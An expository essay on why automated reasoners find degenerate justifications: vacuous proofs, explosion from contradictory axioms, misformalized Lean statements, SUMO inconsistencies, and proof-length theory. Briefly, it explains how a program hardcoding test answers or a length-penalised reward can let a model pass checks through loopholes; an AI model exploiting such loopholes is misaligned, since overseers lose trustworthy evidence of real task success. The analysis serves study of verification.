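# How search order and a preference for short answers lead automated reasoners to degenerate justifications

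## What counts as a degenerate justification

An automated reasoner is a computer program that searches for a justification for an answer, in the broad sense of something a person could offer when asked why the answer is right. Depending on the task, the justification may be a proof of a theorem, a program that does a stated job, or a written chain of reasoning that ends in the right number. The reasoner usually produces many candidates, and a separate procedure, the checker, accepts or rejects each one. For proofs, the checker is software that inspects every step. For programs, it is usually a test suite, a list of inputs with the outputs a correct program would give. When developers train a language model to reason, the checker is a reward function, which turns the model's text into a score.

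A degenerate justification is one that the checker accepts even though it does not rest on what the task's author meant to test. For example, a program may pass ten tests because it contains a table of the ten answers. An intended justification supports the answer for the reason the author had in mind. The gap between what the checker accepts and what the author intended is a loophole. Many reasoners try short or easily computed candidates before long ones, and a candidate that uses a loophole is often short, so the search order can decide which kind of justification the reasoner finds.

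### What a proof checker certifies

A formal system has a language and a set of rules. The language has an exact grammar, so a machine can check whether a string of symbols is a sentence. The rules determine which sentences one may derive from others. For example, one may derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Many systems also have axioms, which are sentences one may use without deriving them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a rule to earlier sentences in the list.

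The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves that the standard rules are sound, meaning that no derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A machine that only compares strings with these rules can therefore guarantee that its conclusion is true if its premises are.

Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, takes advantage of this. In *Lecture 14*, notes from an MIT class, Subramanian (2026) describes its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who or what wrote it, so a reasoner is free to guess. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their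 most capable agent solved nine. A basic agent, which only alternated between generating proofs with a language model and checking them in Lean, solved the same nine, though at greater cost on the hardest ones.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean settles only the first. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the kernel's check as one step in a longer pipeline, in which a person or a program translates an informal problem into Lean, a prover produces a proof, the kernel checks it, and an evaluator reports a score. The kernel verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it does not verify the translation or the score.

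### A conditional with a false first half

Classical logic supplies a small example of a degenerate justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* calls the standard reading of "if A then B" "logic's first surprise". On this reading, the sentence is false only when A is true and B is false, so whenever A is false, the sentence is true whether or not B is. Logicians call it vacuously true. Someone who has to prove "if A then B" can assume A and work towards B, or can just refute A, which gives a proof that contains nothing about B.

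Suppose a mathematician wants a formal proof of Fermat's theorem that every prime number of the form 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares, as 13 is 4 + 9. She types the statement into a proof assistant but leaves out the "+ 1". The formal statement now concerns primes of the form 4k, and there are none, because every multiple of 4 is even and the only even prime is 2. That observation completes the proof. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, even though it has nothing to do with squares. This is a vacuous proof, meaning a valid proof that works only because its assumptions cannot all be true.

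What turns a refutation of A into a proof of "if A then B" is the principle of explosion, by which everything follows from a contradiction. With the rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on classical logic, the derivation takes three lines, for any sentences A and B:

1. Assume A, not-A and not-B. These assumptions yield both A and not-A.
2. An assumption that leads to a sentence and its negation must go, so A and not-A together yield not-not-B.
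3. Two negations cancel, so A and not-A together yield B.

If A has been refuted, not-A is available. A reasoner can then assume A, use the three lines to derive B, and conclude "if A then B". The derivation has the same number of lines whether B is a deep theorem or the claim that 2 + 2 = 5, so explosion limits how long the shortest proof of any statement in a contradictory system can be.

Some logicians reject explosion on grounds of relevance. In an example from the same entry, someone's premises about human nature turn out to imply both that a hot dog is a sandwich and that it is not. Explosion would then allow us to conclude that the economy is sound, which is unrelated to those premises. Relevance logics are mostly built to block that inference, so a prover that used one would lose this shortcut but not the others. For example, a mistyped theorem can be easy to prove for reasons that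 have nothing to do with contradiction, and a relevance logic would accept that proof too.

*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) instead blames the reader. It answers the old complaint that a false proposition implies any proposition by arguing that people misapply and misread the conditional. This seems the better diagnosis for proof checking. In the case of the missing "+ 1", the rules of logic worked correctly, and the mistake would be to take the accepted proof as evidence of a link between primes and squares. The defence is harder to extend to sentences about what would have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, Quine pointed out in 1950 that "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" is vacuously true on this reading whenever nobody struck the match. "If I had struck this match, it would have turned into a fish"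 is then true as well, yet anyone choosing between actions needs to distinguish the two.

Vacuity is not a defect in itself, though. Proofs by induction often begin with a case that holds vacuously, and this is acceptable because the substantive reasoning is in the rest of the proof.

### Invalid proofs, wrong statements, bad premises

People who say that a machine's proof is "bad" may have quite different faults in mind.

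An invalid proof contains a step that does not follow. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Three have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. Proof checkers are extremely good at catching this kind of mistake, but they have bugs too. The release notes for The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe a flaw, since repaired, that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of a falsehood. An invalid proof that gets through because of such a flaw counts as degenerate, since the checker accepted it.

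A proof can be valid at every step and still prove the wrong statement if the problem was misformalized, meaning that the formal statement differs in meaning from the informal problem. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 refutes the statement. This error is fairly harmless because it makes the theorem false, so no proof will compile. Errors that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite Erdős Problem 124, which the AI prover Aristotle resolved in a weaker form than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed that the formal statement was weaker until the trivial proof appeared.

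Labels give no protection here. Anyone can write down a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns, and a proof of that statement need have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis. Nor does the mere presence of Lean code beside a paper. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with some, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.)

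A proof can also be valid and reach exactly the right statement, but start from bad premises. Lean lets users declare new axioms, including false ones, and the kernel then checks only that the theorem follows from them. If the axioms contradict each other, every statement can be proved from them (the principle of explosion). *The ATP Process*, a University of Miami teaching page on automated theorem proving, therefore tells students to test the axioms for consistency before they try to prove anything, and to carry on "(and worry)" if the test is inconclusive. Once they have a proof, they should check whether it used the conjecture. Many provers add the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and search for a contradiction, so a contradiction that doesn't use the negated conjecture came from the axioms alone.

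Contradictory hypotheses are easy to confuse with contradictory axioms. An exchange in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022) shows the difference. Yakov Pechersky derived 3 = 4 from 1 = 2 in two ways. In the first, 1 = 2 is a hypothesis of the lemma, so he proved the true statement "if 1 = 2 then 3 = 4", and Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms lists none. In the second, 1 = 2 is a separate lemma with the placeholder "sorry" in place of its proof, and 3 = 4 follows without any hypothesis. Here the command lists the "sorry". It doesn't detect an impossible hypothesis because the hypothesis is part of the statement being proved. To find one, someone has to read the statement or run a tool that looks for contradictions among its assumptions.

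### Ways of preferring a short answer

Search order affects how long the search takes, but it can change the result only when more than one candidate would pass the check. A preference for short answers can enter a reasoner in more than one way, and what one can conclude from a degenerate result depends on how it entered.

Shortest-first search takes a checker and an alphabet. It tries every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on, and returns the first that the checker accepts. No acceptable string is shorter than the one it returns. If some degenerate justification is shorter than every intended one, the search therefore always returns a degenerate one. The method is also impractically slow for long strings, since with fifty symbols there are about 10¹⁷ strings of length ten.

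Cheapest-first search takes in premises, a goal and a rule for scoring statements, such as counting their symbols. It keeps a queue of statements, removes the one with the lowest score, combines it with the statements it has already processed, and adds the consequences to the queue. When the goal appears, it returns the proof that led to it. Because the rule scores individual statements rather than the whole proof, the proof need not be short. A thirty-line proof with five symbols per line may well come out before a three-line proof that includes a statement of eighty symbols.

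A length penalty belongs to training. It takes in justifications that a model has written, together with the checker's verdicts, and the training step returns an altered model. In the simplest version

score = c − λL,

where c is 1 if the checker accepts the justification and 0 if it does not, L is the length, and λ sets the price of length. Let λ be 0.001 per word. An intended justification of 600 words then scores 0.4, and a degenerate one of 100 words scores 0.9, so training pushes the model towards the degenerate one if the model ever produces it. The penalty can also do something that neither kind of search can. A correct justification of 1,200 words scores −0.2, while a ten-word guess that the checker rejects scores −0.01. A search returns only what the checker has accepted, whereas a penalty that is too steep rewards giving up.

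A language model that keeps writing proofs until one passes, like the basic agent that Chaudhuri and colleagues tested, also has a search order, which its probabilities determine. Nobody deliberately built a length preference into that order, so one would have to measure whether it favours short proofs.

### Whose intention

The word "intended" refers to a person's purpose and has no formal definition. It could hardly have a useful one here, because if a task's designer could state the whole purpose as a formal criterion, the designer would use that criterion as the checker and there would be no loophole.

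Lean's strictest tool, comparator, comes fairly close. A trusted person writes a challenge file containing the exact statement, and comparator confirms that a submission proves that statement, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference still lists human error in the challenge file among the remaining risks. The file's author may write a statement that differs from the one they meant.

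Sometimes the proof itself is evidence that the formal statement is right. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully, and argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, such as a garbled definition that drops a group from the list, but it is no evidence against errors that make the theorem weaker, because a weaker theorem is easier to prove.

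Whether a justification is degenerate also depends on whose purpose it is meant to serve. The one-line proof that no prime is a multiple of 4 is degenerate for the mathematician who wanted sums of squares, but it is what a colleague checking her file for typing errors should look for. Calling a justification degenerate therefore means judging what someone wanted, and that judgement is only as good as the evidence of their aim. For an Erdős problem, the formal statement can be compared with an informal one. When the only record of the aim is a test suite or a reward function, it may be impossible to tell whether a surprising answer is a cheat or a good idea.

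## Why a loophole is often the shorter proof

Let d be the length of the shortest degenerate justification that the checker accepts, and m the length of the shortest intended one. Shortest-first search returns a degenerate justification if d is less than m, and an intended one if d is greater. If the two are equal, it returns whichever string comes first alphabetically, which has nothing to do with the task. A loophole that is only one symbol shorter is enough for the search to return a degenerate justification, even if there are thousands of intended justifications of length m.

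That is true by definition, but the claim that d is less than m on many tasks, especially hard ones, needs an argument.

### The crossover

The intended proof and the loophole compete only if both pass the check. In the case of the missing "+ 1", the intended proof did not pass, because the usual argument about primes of the form 4k + 1 proves nothing about primes of the form 4k. Suppose instead that the mathematician types the theorem correctly but leaves in an extra hypothesis from an earlier draft, that the prime is even. The intended proof still passes, since a proof may ignore a hypothesis. A two-line proof also passes, because a number of the form 4k + 1 is odd, which contradicts the extra hypothesis.

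Now suppose she leaves the same hypothesis in a much harder theorem about the same primes. The shortest known intended proof grows from a page to a book, but the vacuous proof barely changes, because it uses the conclusion only as its last line. In general, the loophole's length d stays roughly fixed as tasks get harder, because the loophole belongs to the checker or to the assumptions. The intended proof's length m grows, so at some level of difficulty the loophole becomes the shorter proof.

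Suppose a loophole can prove any of five exercises in 300 symbols, while their shortest intended proofs take 50, 120, 280, 700 and 1,900 symbols. Shortest-first search returns the intended proof for the first three exercises and the loophole for the last two. Someone who tests the reasoner only on easy exercises, whose proofs are quick to read, will find nothing wrong.

For some theories, one can prove that m outgrows any fixed loophole. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every sentence whether it has a proof. If some computable function f gave an upper limit on the length of each theorem's shortest proof in terms of the theorem's own length, a program could decide provability by trying every string up to that limit. So for any computable f, some theorem of length n has no proof as short as f(n),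 as Pudlak (1998) notes for first-order logic in *The Lengths of Proofs*. This describes only the worst cases, and typical theorems may have much shorter proofs.

### When the axioms contradict each other

The principle of explosion is the clearest example of a loophole that takes a fixed number of steps. Suppose the axioms yield a contradiction in r steps, so that some proof of r lines contains both A and not-A. In one of the standard calculi that Pudlak describes, three more lines then prove any statement B, for a total of r + 3. Those lines are the axiom "if not-A, then if A then B", then "if A then B", and then B.

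In a calculus with a rule that goes straight from A and not-A to B, this step takes one line, for a total of r + 1. Either way, the total limits how long the shortest proof of any sentence can be. If r is 12, every sentence in the language, true or false, has a proof of at most 15 lines. Every theorem whose intended proof is longer than that gets the degenerate proof instead.

Counting symbols instead of lines changes the bound a little, because the proof writes out B three times. If the contradiction takes s symbols, the proof of B takes about s + 3|B|, where |B| is the length of B, plus a constant that depends on A. Suppose someone adds to PA an axiom that contradicts it, and that the intended proofs are those that use PA alone. However large s is, the bound on the proof of B is a computable function of |B|, so the undecidability argument shows that some theorems of PA can be proved in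 fewer symbols from the contradiction than from PA alone.

The bound also suggests two signs that axioms are contradictory. Easy theorems keep their ordinary proofs, but as theorems get harder, proof lengths stop growing at about r lines. Proofs of unrelated hard theorems also begin the same way. These signs are worth checking for because such contradictions have turned up in axiom sets in serious use.

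### Weighting candidates by length

Many reasoners draw candidates at random, with short ones more likely, rather than going through them in order. In the simplest model, a coin toss decides each bit of the justification. Justifications are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, which makes it clear when to stop. A particular justification of L bits then has probability 2^−L.

If a loophole is 40 bits long and the intended answer is 60, the ratio of their probabilities is 2⁻⁴⁰ / 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A reasoner that keeps drawing until the checker accepts something is therefore about a million times as likely to end with the loophole as with the intended answer.

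Unlike in shortest-first search, it matters here how much shorter the loophole is. An advantage of one bit gives odds of only two to one. The number of candidates matters too, because the probabilities of separate justifications add up. A million different intended answers of 60 bits would together be about as likely as the loophole, but only if they differed in substance. If they differ only in variable names or idle steps, the loophole has such variants too and keeps its advantage.

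The coin-tossing model may not fit a real reasoner well. A coin-tossing program would need about a trillion draws on average to hit even the 40-bit loophole, whereas a language model assigns far higher probabilities to text that resembles its training data. The formula holds for any sampler if the length of a justification is defined as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the sampler assigns to it. But under that definition, the candidate with fewer symbols is not necessarily the shorter one. A language model trained on textbooks may be more likely to write out a standard sixty-line proof than a three-line trick.

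### How much a new axiom can shorten a proof

A contradiction is an extreme case of a premise that the intended proof does not use. Consistent premises can also shorten proofs, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no computable function limits how much shorter the proofs can get.

Gödel stated the first such result in 1936. It concerns a sequence of theories that starts with PA, followed by a stronger theory that also covers sets of numbers, then one that also covers sets of those sets, and so on. As Buss (2021) recounts in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Gödel stated that for sentences provable in both a theory and the next one up, no computable function limits the length of the shortest proof in the lower theory in terms of the length of the shortest proof in the higher one. Gödel measured length in lines and never published a proof. Others later proved the theorem for length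 in symbols, and also for lines when the language has only function symbols that take one argument. In 1994, Buss found families of sentences for which some fixed number of lines is enough to prove every sentence in the higher theory, but no fixed number is enough in the lower one.

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, proved a version for a single new axiom. Let T be a theory and α a sentence such that T together with not-α is undecidable. Then there is no computable function f such that every theorem of T with a proof of n symbols from T plus α also has a proof of at most f(n) symbols from T alone. The undecidability condition is mild, since it holds whenever a program can list the axioms of T, T includes some basic arithmetic, and α is not already a theorem.

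The proof is short enough to give, in the form in which Pudlak presents it:

1. Suppose there were such an f. Take any sentence φ and consider "α or φ".
2. With α as an axiom, this has a trivial proof, which cites α and adds "or φ". Its length is easy to compute.
3. So if "α or φ" is a theorem of T, f limits the length of its shortest proof in T. A program could try every string up to that limit and find out whether it is a theorem.
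4. But "α or φ" is a theorem of T exactly when φ follows from T together with not-α. The program would therefore decide what follows from T together with not-α, and by assumption no program can.

The trivial proof in step 2 only cites the extra axiom and contains no reasoning about φ. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem shows that a proof without that axiom can be longer by more than any computable function. If the person who set the task wanted a proof from T alone, the trivial proof is degenerate.

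An extra axiom can shorten a proof without making it suspect, because if the axiom is true, so is the conclusion. Pudlak gives the example of taking Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and adding the axiom that it is consistent. Most mathematicians already believe this axiom, and it makes some proofs much shorter. There is little evidence about how often extra axioms have this effect in ordinary mathematics. Pudlak reported in 1998 that logicians could prove large lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems.

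### Contradictions too long to reach

The explosion bound can also be reassuring. If the shortest proof of a contradiction has a billion lines, a search that stops after a million will never find it. Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971) uses this principle to build contradictory theories and shows that their short proofs are trustworthy.

The theories are meant to capture the idea that some numbers are too large for anyone to count to. Parikh added a predicate F to PA, where F(x) means that x is feasible. In Carbone's (1999) version, from *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, the main axioms are that 0 is feasible, that x + 1 is feasible if x is, that sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible, that every number below a feasible one is feasible, and that a certain enormous number θ is not. F may not appear in PA's induction axioms, because a few lines of induction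 would then prove that every number is feasible, including θ.

The theory is still contradictory, because one can start at 0 and add 1 until reaching θ. How large θ needs to be depends on how far a short proof can get. Suppose θ is a trillion. Start with the feasible number 2 and square it six times to get 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The last number is feasible because products of feasible numbers are feasible, and it is larger than a trillion, so a trillion is feasible too. The contradiction takes perhaps a few dozen lines. Proofs that use general lemmas reach large numbers much faster than repeated squaring does, so θ has to be very large to avoid a short contradiction.

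Parikh proved that a large enough θ does work. As Buss explains in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, if a sentence that does not contain F has a short enough proof in the contradictory theory, relative to θ, then it is already a theorem of PA. θ has to be larger than any fixed stack of exponentials applied to the length of the proof. Carbone showed that this requirement is optimal, so no better theorem would allow a modest θ. Vladimir Sazonov, whom Silver quotes in *unsurveyability* (1998), put the length of the shortest contradiction in theories of this kind above roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number of 302 digits.

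Still, short proofs in such a theory can be trusted only to reach conclusions that are theorems of PA. The proofs themselves may rest on the false axiom that θ is not feasible. Suppose a short proof shows that a number t is feasible. If θ were no larger than t, θ would also be feasible, which contradicts the axiom, so t is less than θ. This conclusion is true, but the proof doesn't explain why, because it never works out how large θ is. Carbone describes short proofs of true inequalities that use the axiom in this way, and found no general way to extract a proof in PA from a short proof in the contradictory theory.

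In *On Feasible Numbers*, Sazonov (1995) raises a different objection, that Parikh's θ is too large. People would call far smaller numbers infeasible, but lowering θ to such a number makes the proof of a contradiction short enough to be feasible again. Sazonov therefore restricts the logic by giving up the cut rule, which allows a proof to establish a lemma once and then use it elsewhere. This keeps proofs of contradictions long but also makes legitimate proofs far longer, so its benefit to a shortest-first search is doubtful.

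### Proving that no short contradiction exists

Parikh could choose where the contradiction would be. For an ordinary theory T, we would like to show that no proof in T of at most n symbols, for some n, ends in the contradiction 0 = 1. Logicians call this a finite consistency statement and write it Con_T(n).

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove that it has no contradictions of any length, but the theory can still prove each Con_T(n). One proof lists every string of up to n symbols and checks that none is a proof of 0 = 1. The list grows exponentially with n, so this proof is far too long for any useful n. Pudlak proved that proofs of length polynomial in n exist, first for a large class of theories with finitely many axioms and then for PA and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory. The idea is to define truth inside T for formulas of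 limited complexity, then show that the axioms are true in this sense, that each rule preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true.

Friedman in 1979 and Pudlak in 1986 showed that if T is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that are easy to recognise, then every proof of Con_T(n) in T has more than n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. According to Buss, under suitable conditions some constant multiple of n symbols is enough, and some constant multiple of n/(log n)² is necessary. Proving in T that a search space has no contradictions up to length n therefore takes about as many symbols as writing out one proof of length n. Adding the consistency of T as an axiom reduces this to the order of log n, because the proof only has to substitute n into a general statement.

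An accepted proof of Con_T(n) in T is no evidence for anyone who doubts T, because if T contains a short contradiction, it also proves Con_T(n) by explosion. The proof has value only when it comes from a theory that the doubter trusts more, so it matters what a theory can certify about others with short proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) describes Pudlak's conjecture that T has no polynomial proofs of the finite consistency of T plus the axiom that T is consistent. The paper shows that PA does have polynomial proofs of the finite consistency of PA plus a weaker axiom of "slow" consistency.

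### Finding the shortest proof

The argument so far assumes that the reasoner finds the shortest justification. Whether it can, even in principle, depends on what we count as length.

If length means the number of symbols, a program can decide whether a formula has a proof of at most k symbols by checking the finitely many strings up to that length. If it means the number of lines, this method fails, because a line can be arbitrarily long and infinitely many proofs have k lines. Buss (1989), in *The Undecidability of k-Provability*, studied the sequent calculus, a standard system of logic, with a modest stock of function and relation symbols. He showed that no program can determine for every formula and every k whether the formula has a proof of at most k lines. His proof encodes equations about whole numbers in the terms that a k-line proof might contain, and no program can decide whether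 such equations have solutions. Farmer (1989), in *The k-Provability Problem for Gentzen-Style Sequent Systems*, proved that the question is decidable for the same calculus without the cut rule. So when length is measured in lines, it may be impossible to compute in advance which side of the crossover a task is on.

When proof length is measured in symbols, whether a formula has a proof of a given length is decidable, but not easy to decide. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could do this for proofs of n symbols. He thought a time proportional to n or n² was quite possible, and saw that such a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Buss points out that a machine this fast would imply P = NP, and argues that this is implausible because mathematics is hard for both people and machines.

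Practical provers therefore return whatever proof they find. In *How to Discover Short, Shorter, and the Shortest Proofs of Unsatisfiability*, Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues measured how far these proofs are from the shortest. They worked with SAT solvers, which determine whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. When no assignment does, the solver can output a proof. Each step in the kind of proof they studied applies the resolution rule, which derives "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not-x". The proof is complete when it derives the empty condition, which no assignment can satisfy.

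One study took proofs from CaDiCaL, a leading solver, removed the steps that nothing depended on, and compared the rest with the shortest proofs its own search could find. On small random formulas, where the study could establish the true minimum, a quarter of the solver's proofs were at least 50% longer than necessary. On 878 formulas from past solver competitions, the search typically shortened the proofs by 15 to 50%, and on planning problems the median proof shrank by half. The largest reduction was on a problem about routing several robots, where a proof of more than four million steps shrank to fewer than 25,000, a factor of 163. For most of the larger formulas, the study could not show that its own proofs were the shortest, so the real gaps may be wider.

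These numbers weaken the crossover argument but don't overturn it. Suppose a prover never returns a proof more than g times as long as the shortest one available. Let d be the length of the loophole proof and m the length of the shortest intended proof. If g × d is less than m, any proof the prover returns is shorter than every intended proof, so it must be degenerate. With g = 2 and a loophole of 40 lines, the prover never returns an intended proof of more than 80 lines. If the shortest intended proof has between 41 and 80 lines, the prover may return either kind. The crossover is therefore a range of lengths instead of a single point, but hard tasks have intended proofs longer than that range, so the prover still returns degenerate proofs for them.

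A factor of 163 is a very wide band, though, and no reliable g is available in general. Sidorov and colleagues cite a result that, under plausible assumptions, no efficient method can always find a resolution proof whose length is polynomial in that of the shortest. Their experiment covers only resolution, while current solvers also use stronger rules. It also doesn't measure how often a solver picks a loophole, since all the proofs compared were proofs of the same correct claim. It does show that one cannot infer from the existence of a short loophole that a real prover will return it.

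### When shortness favours the intended answer

The bias disappears if there is no loophole, and it does no harm on easy tasks, where m is below d. Limiting the length can also help, because a search that stops before it reaches length d returns either an intended justification or nothing. But setting the limit requires some idea of d, and people who know how long a loophole is can usually remove it.

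Some loopholes get longer as more tests are added. A program that stores the expected answers in a table grows with every test, while the intended program stays the same length. With enough tests the table is longer, so shortest-first search finds the intended program first. This is similar to the statistical case for preferring short programs, which depends on the data becoming longer than the explanation. Explosion is different because a contradiction gets no longer when there are more theorems to prove.

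Making intended proofs shorter also moves the crossover. Lemmas are one way to do this. Pudlak shows that removing the cut rule, which lets a proof use lemmas, can lengthen the proof by more than any fixed number of repeated exponentials. A prover that has to rederive everything may therefore need far longer intended proofs. A richer vocabulary can also shorten proofs. Gödel-Bernays set theory, which has classes as well as sets, proves the same statements about sets as Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, but some of those statements have vastly shorter proofs in it. Since it proves nothing new about sets, it contains a contradiction only if Zermelo-Fraenkel does. A prover that switches to it can shorten some intended proofs without taking on a new risk of explosion, although an existing contradiction may also become easier to reach.

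## Theorem provers and model checkers that succeed for empty reasons

Working provers rarely go through whole proofs in order of length. E and Vampire, two of the leading automatic theorem provers, are saturation provers, which keep drawing consequences from a set of statements until they derive a contradiction or no new ones remain. Both use best-first search, so whether they return a loophole depends on which statements they select early.

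### The given-clause loop

A saturation prover adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and rewrites everything as clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives with "or" between them, so "if A then B" becomes "not-A or B". The main rule is resolution, as in the SAT solvers' proofs. Resolving x with not-x leaves the empty clause, which has no alternatives. When the prover derives the empty clause, it reports that the conjecture is proved.

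The prover divides its clauses into processed and waiting ones. At the start they are all waiting. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose one waiting clause (the given clause).
2. Resolve it with every processed clause that contains the opposite of one of its alternatives.
3. If this produces the empty clause, stop and return the steps that led to it.
4. Otherwise, count the given clause as processed and add the new clauses to the waiting ones.

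Real provers also handle variables and equality and discard redundant clauses, but step 1 mainly determines the search order. Provers usually choose clauses by weight, which in its simplest form is the number of symbols in the clause. Light clauses are closer to the empty clause and tend to have light consequences. But a prover that went by weight alone could leave a heavy clause waiting forever while lighter ones kept arriving, even if every proof needed the heavy one. Provers therefore take the oldest waiting clause at regular intervals, which are set by the age-weight ratio. At a ratio of 1:4, the prover chooses one clause by age, then four by weight.

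In this basic form, the loop treats the negated conjecture like any other clause, so the prover stops even if it derives the empty clause from the axioms alone.

### Eleven steps or one

Suppose the axioms are Q0 and "if Qi then Q(i+1)" for each i from 0 to 9, and the conjecture is Q10. The input file also contains R and not-R, perhaps because two people who worked on it disagreed. The intended refutation resolves Q0 with "not-Q0 or Q1" to get Q1, then derives Q2, and so on, reaching Q10 after ten steps. The eleventh step resolves Q10 with the negated conjecture, not-Q10. The degenerate refutation takes only one step, which resolves R with not-R.

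Let each letter weigh 1, and let ties go to the older clause. Q0, R, not-R and not-Q10 then weigh 1 each, and the ten implications weigh 2 each. A prover that selects clauses by weight starts with the four light ones, in file order, and derives the empty clause once it has selected both R and not-R, without ever selecting an implication. A prover that selects by age finds the same proof, because it selects every original clause before any derived one, and R and not-R are the only two original clauses that resolve to the empty clause.

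The prover finds the degenerate proof first here partly because R is short, not only because the proof has one step. If R stood for a statement of 30 symbols, a prover that picks the lightest clause first would take Q0, not-Q10 and then the implications, which keep producing new clauses of weight 1. It would finish the eleven-step proof before it picked either R or not-R.

With a ratio of 1:4, the result depends on where the heavy pair appears in the file, even though the axioms and conjecture are the same. If the pair comes first, the prover selects R by age on its first choice and not-R by age on its sixth, and returns the degenerate proof. If the pair comes last, the prover completes the intended proof on its 22nd choice, when its choices by age have only just reached the last implication.

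The set-of-support strategy requires at least one of the two clauses in each resolution step to be the negated conjecture or descend from it. R and not-R are both axioms, so the prover may not combine them. It has to start from not-Q10, which it resolves with "not-Q9 or Q10" to get not-Q9. After ten such steps it reaches not-Q0, and the eleventh resolves not-Q0 with Q0. This is the intended proof run backwards, and the weight of R makes no difference. If the conjecture were an unrelated statement P, an unrestricted prover would "prove" it from R and not-R, while the set-of-support prover would find nothing to resolve with not-P and stop.

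If the axioms are consistent, plain resolution can still prove every theorem under this restriction, but it may miss some when the restriction is combined with others. Horrocks and Voronkov, in *Reasoning Support for Expressive Ontology Languages Using a Theorem Prover*, adapted Vampire to answer queries over thousands of axioms and wanted to keep the search close to the query. Vampire also uses selection functions, which limit the alternatives in a clause that it may resolve on, and it can miss proofs when it combines these with the restriction. They used a modified version of the restriction, and Vampire typically answered a query within a second.

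### Contradictions in large axiom sets

Someone would notice R and not-R in a file of thirteen axioms, but contradictions survive much longer in a knowledge base such as the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), a formal theory of common-sense concepts such as time, processes and organisations. *Large Theory Reasoning with SUMO at CASC*, by Pease, Sutcliffe and colleagues, describes its use in an annual competition for theorem provers, with questions such as whether a banana slug is an invertebrate. In 2008, the organisers also offered a prize for verifying that the axioms were consistent or helping to repair them. The only entrant, Krystof Hoder, found a contradiction in SUMO and its mid-level extension. Horrocks and Voronkov had already found many axioms that caused contradictions in every version of SUMO they tried.

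Its maintainers repaired the faults as they surfaced. A file of 55,588 formulas from the 2010 release was thought to be consistent until the 2012 competition exposed another contradiction. Pease and Schulz report in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* that, in these competitions, provers that could not find a contradiction in the full theory found one once they had a conjecture to prove. They used the conjecture to select a small group of axioms that seemed relevant to it, and the group happened to contain the contradiction. The provers in those runs found a degenerate proof first, although Pease and Schulz do not say how often an intended proof was also within reach.

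In 2017, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues turned this observation into a method in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*. They took three sets of 600 symbols from the SUMO file: the most frequent, the least frequent and a random selection. For each symbol, they picked starting formulas by three methods, then ran nine versions of a filter that adds formulas defining the symbols collected so far. This produced 48,600 subsets of the axioms, and E had three seconds to find a contradiction in each.

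E found 653 of the subsets contradictory and 6,566 consistent, and ran out of time on the other 85%. Of the contradictory subsets, 623 were built around the most frequent symbols. The results also depended heavily on subset size. E found no contradictions in the subsets from a filter that stopped at about 100 formulas. It found 241 contradictory subsets from each of two filters with medians of 322 and 385 formulas, and none from the four filters with medians above 6,000. The smallest subsets presumably left out an axiom that the contradiction needed, while the largest gave E too many other clauses to choose from. These tests had no conjecture, so they measure how easily a prover could reach the contradiction, not how often it would do so before finding an intended proof.

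The 653 results had 67 distinct cores, where a core is the set of axioms used to derive the contradiction. One axiom appeared in all 67. It was meant to define the union of two classes, but used the relation "is an instance of" instead of "is a member of". Once Schulz and colleagues removed it, they found no more contradictions.

The printed formula has a second flaw. Under the formula, U is the union of C1 and C2 exactly when this conditional is true: if all three are sets or classes, then their instances match up in a certain way. If C1 is not a set or class, but a banana slug, for example, the conditional is vacuously true for every U. Everything then equals the union of C1 and C2, and therefore everything equals everything else. This is a contradiction because SUMO declares some things to be different.

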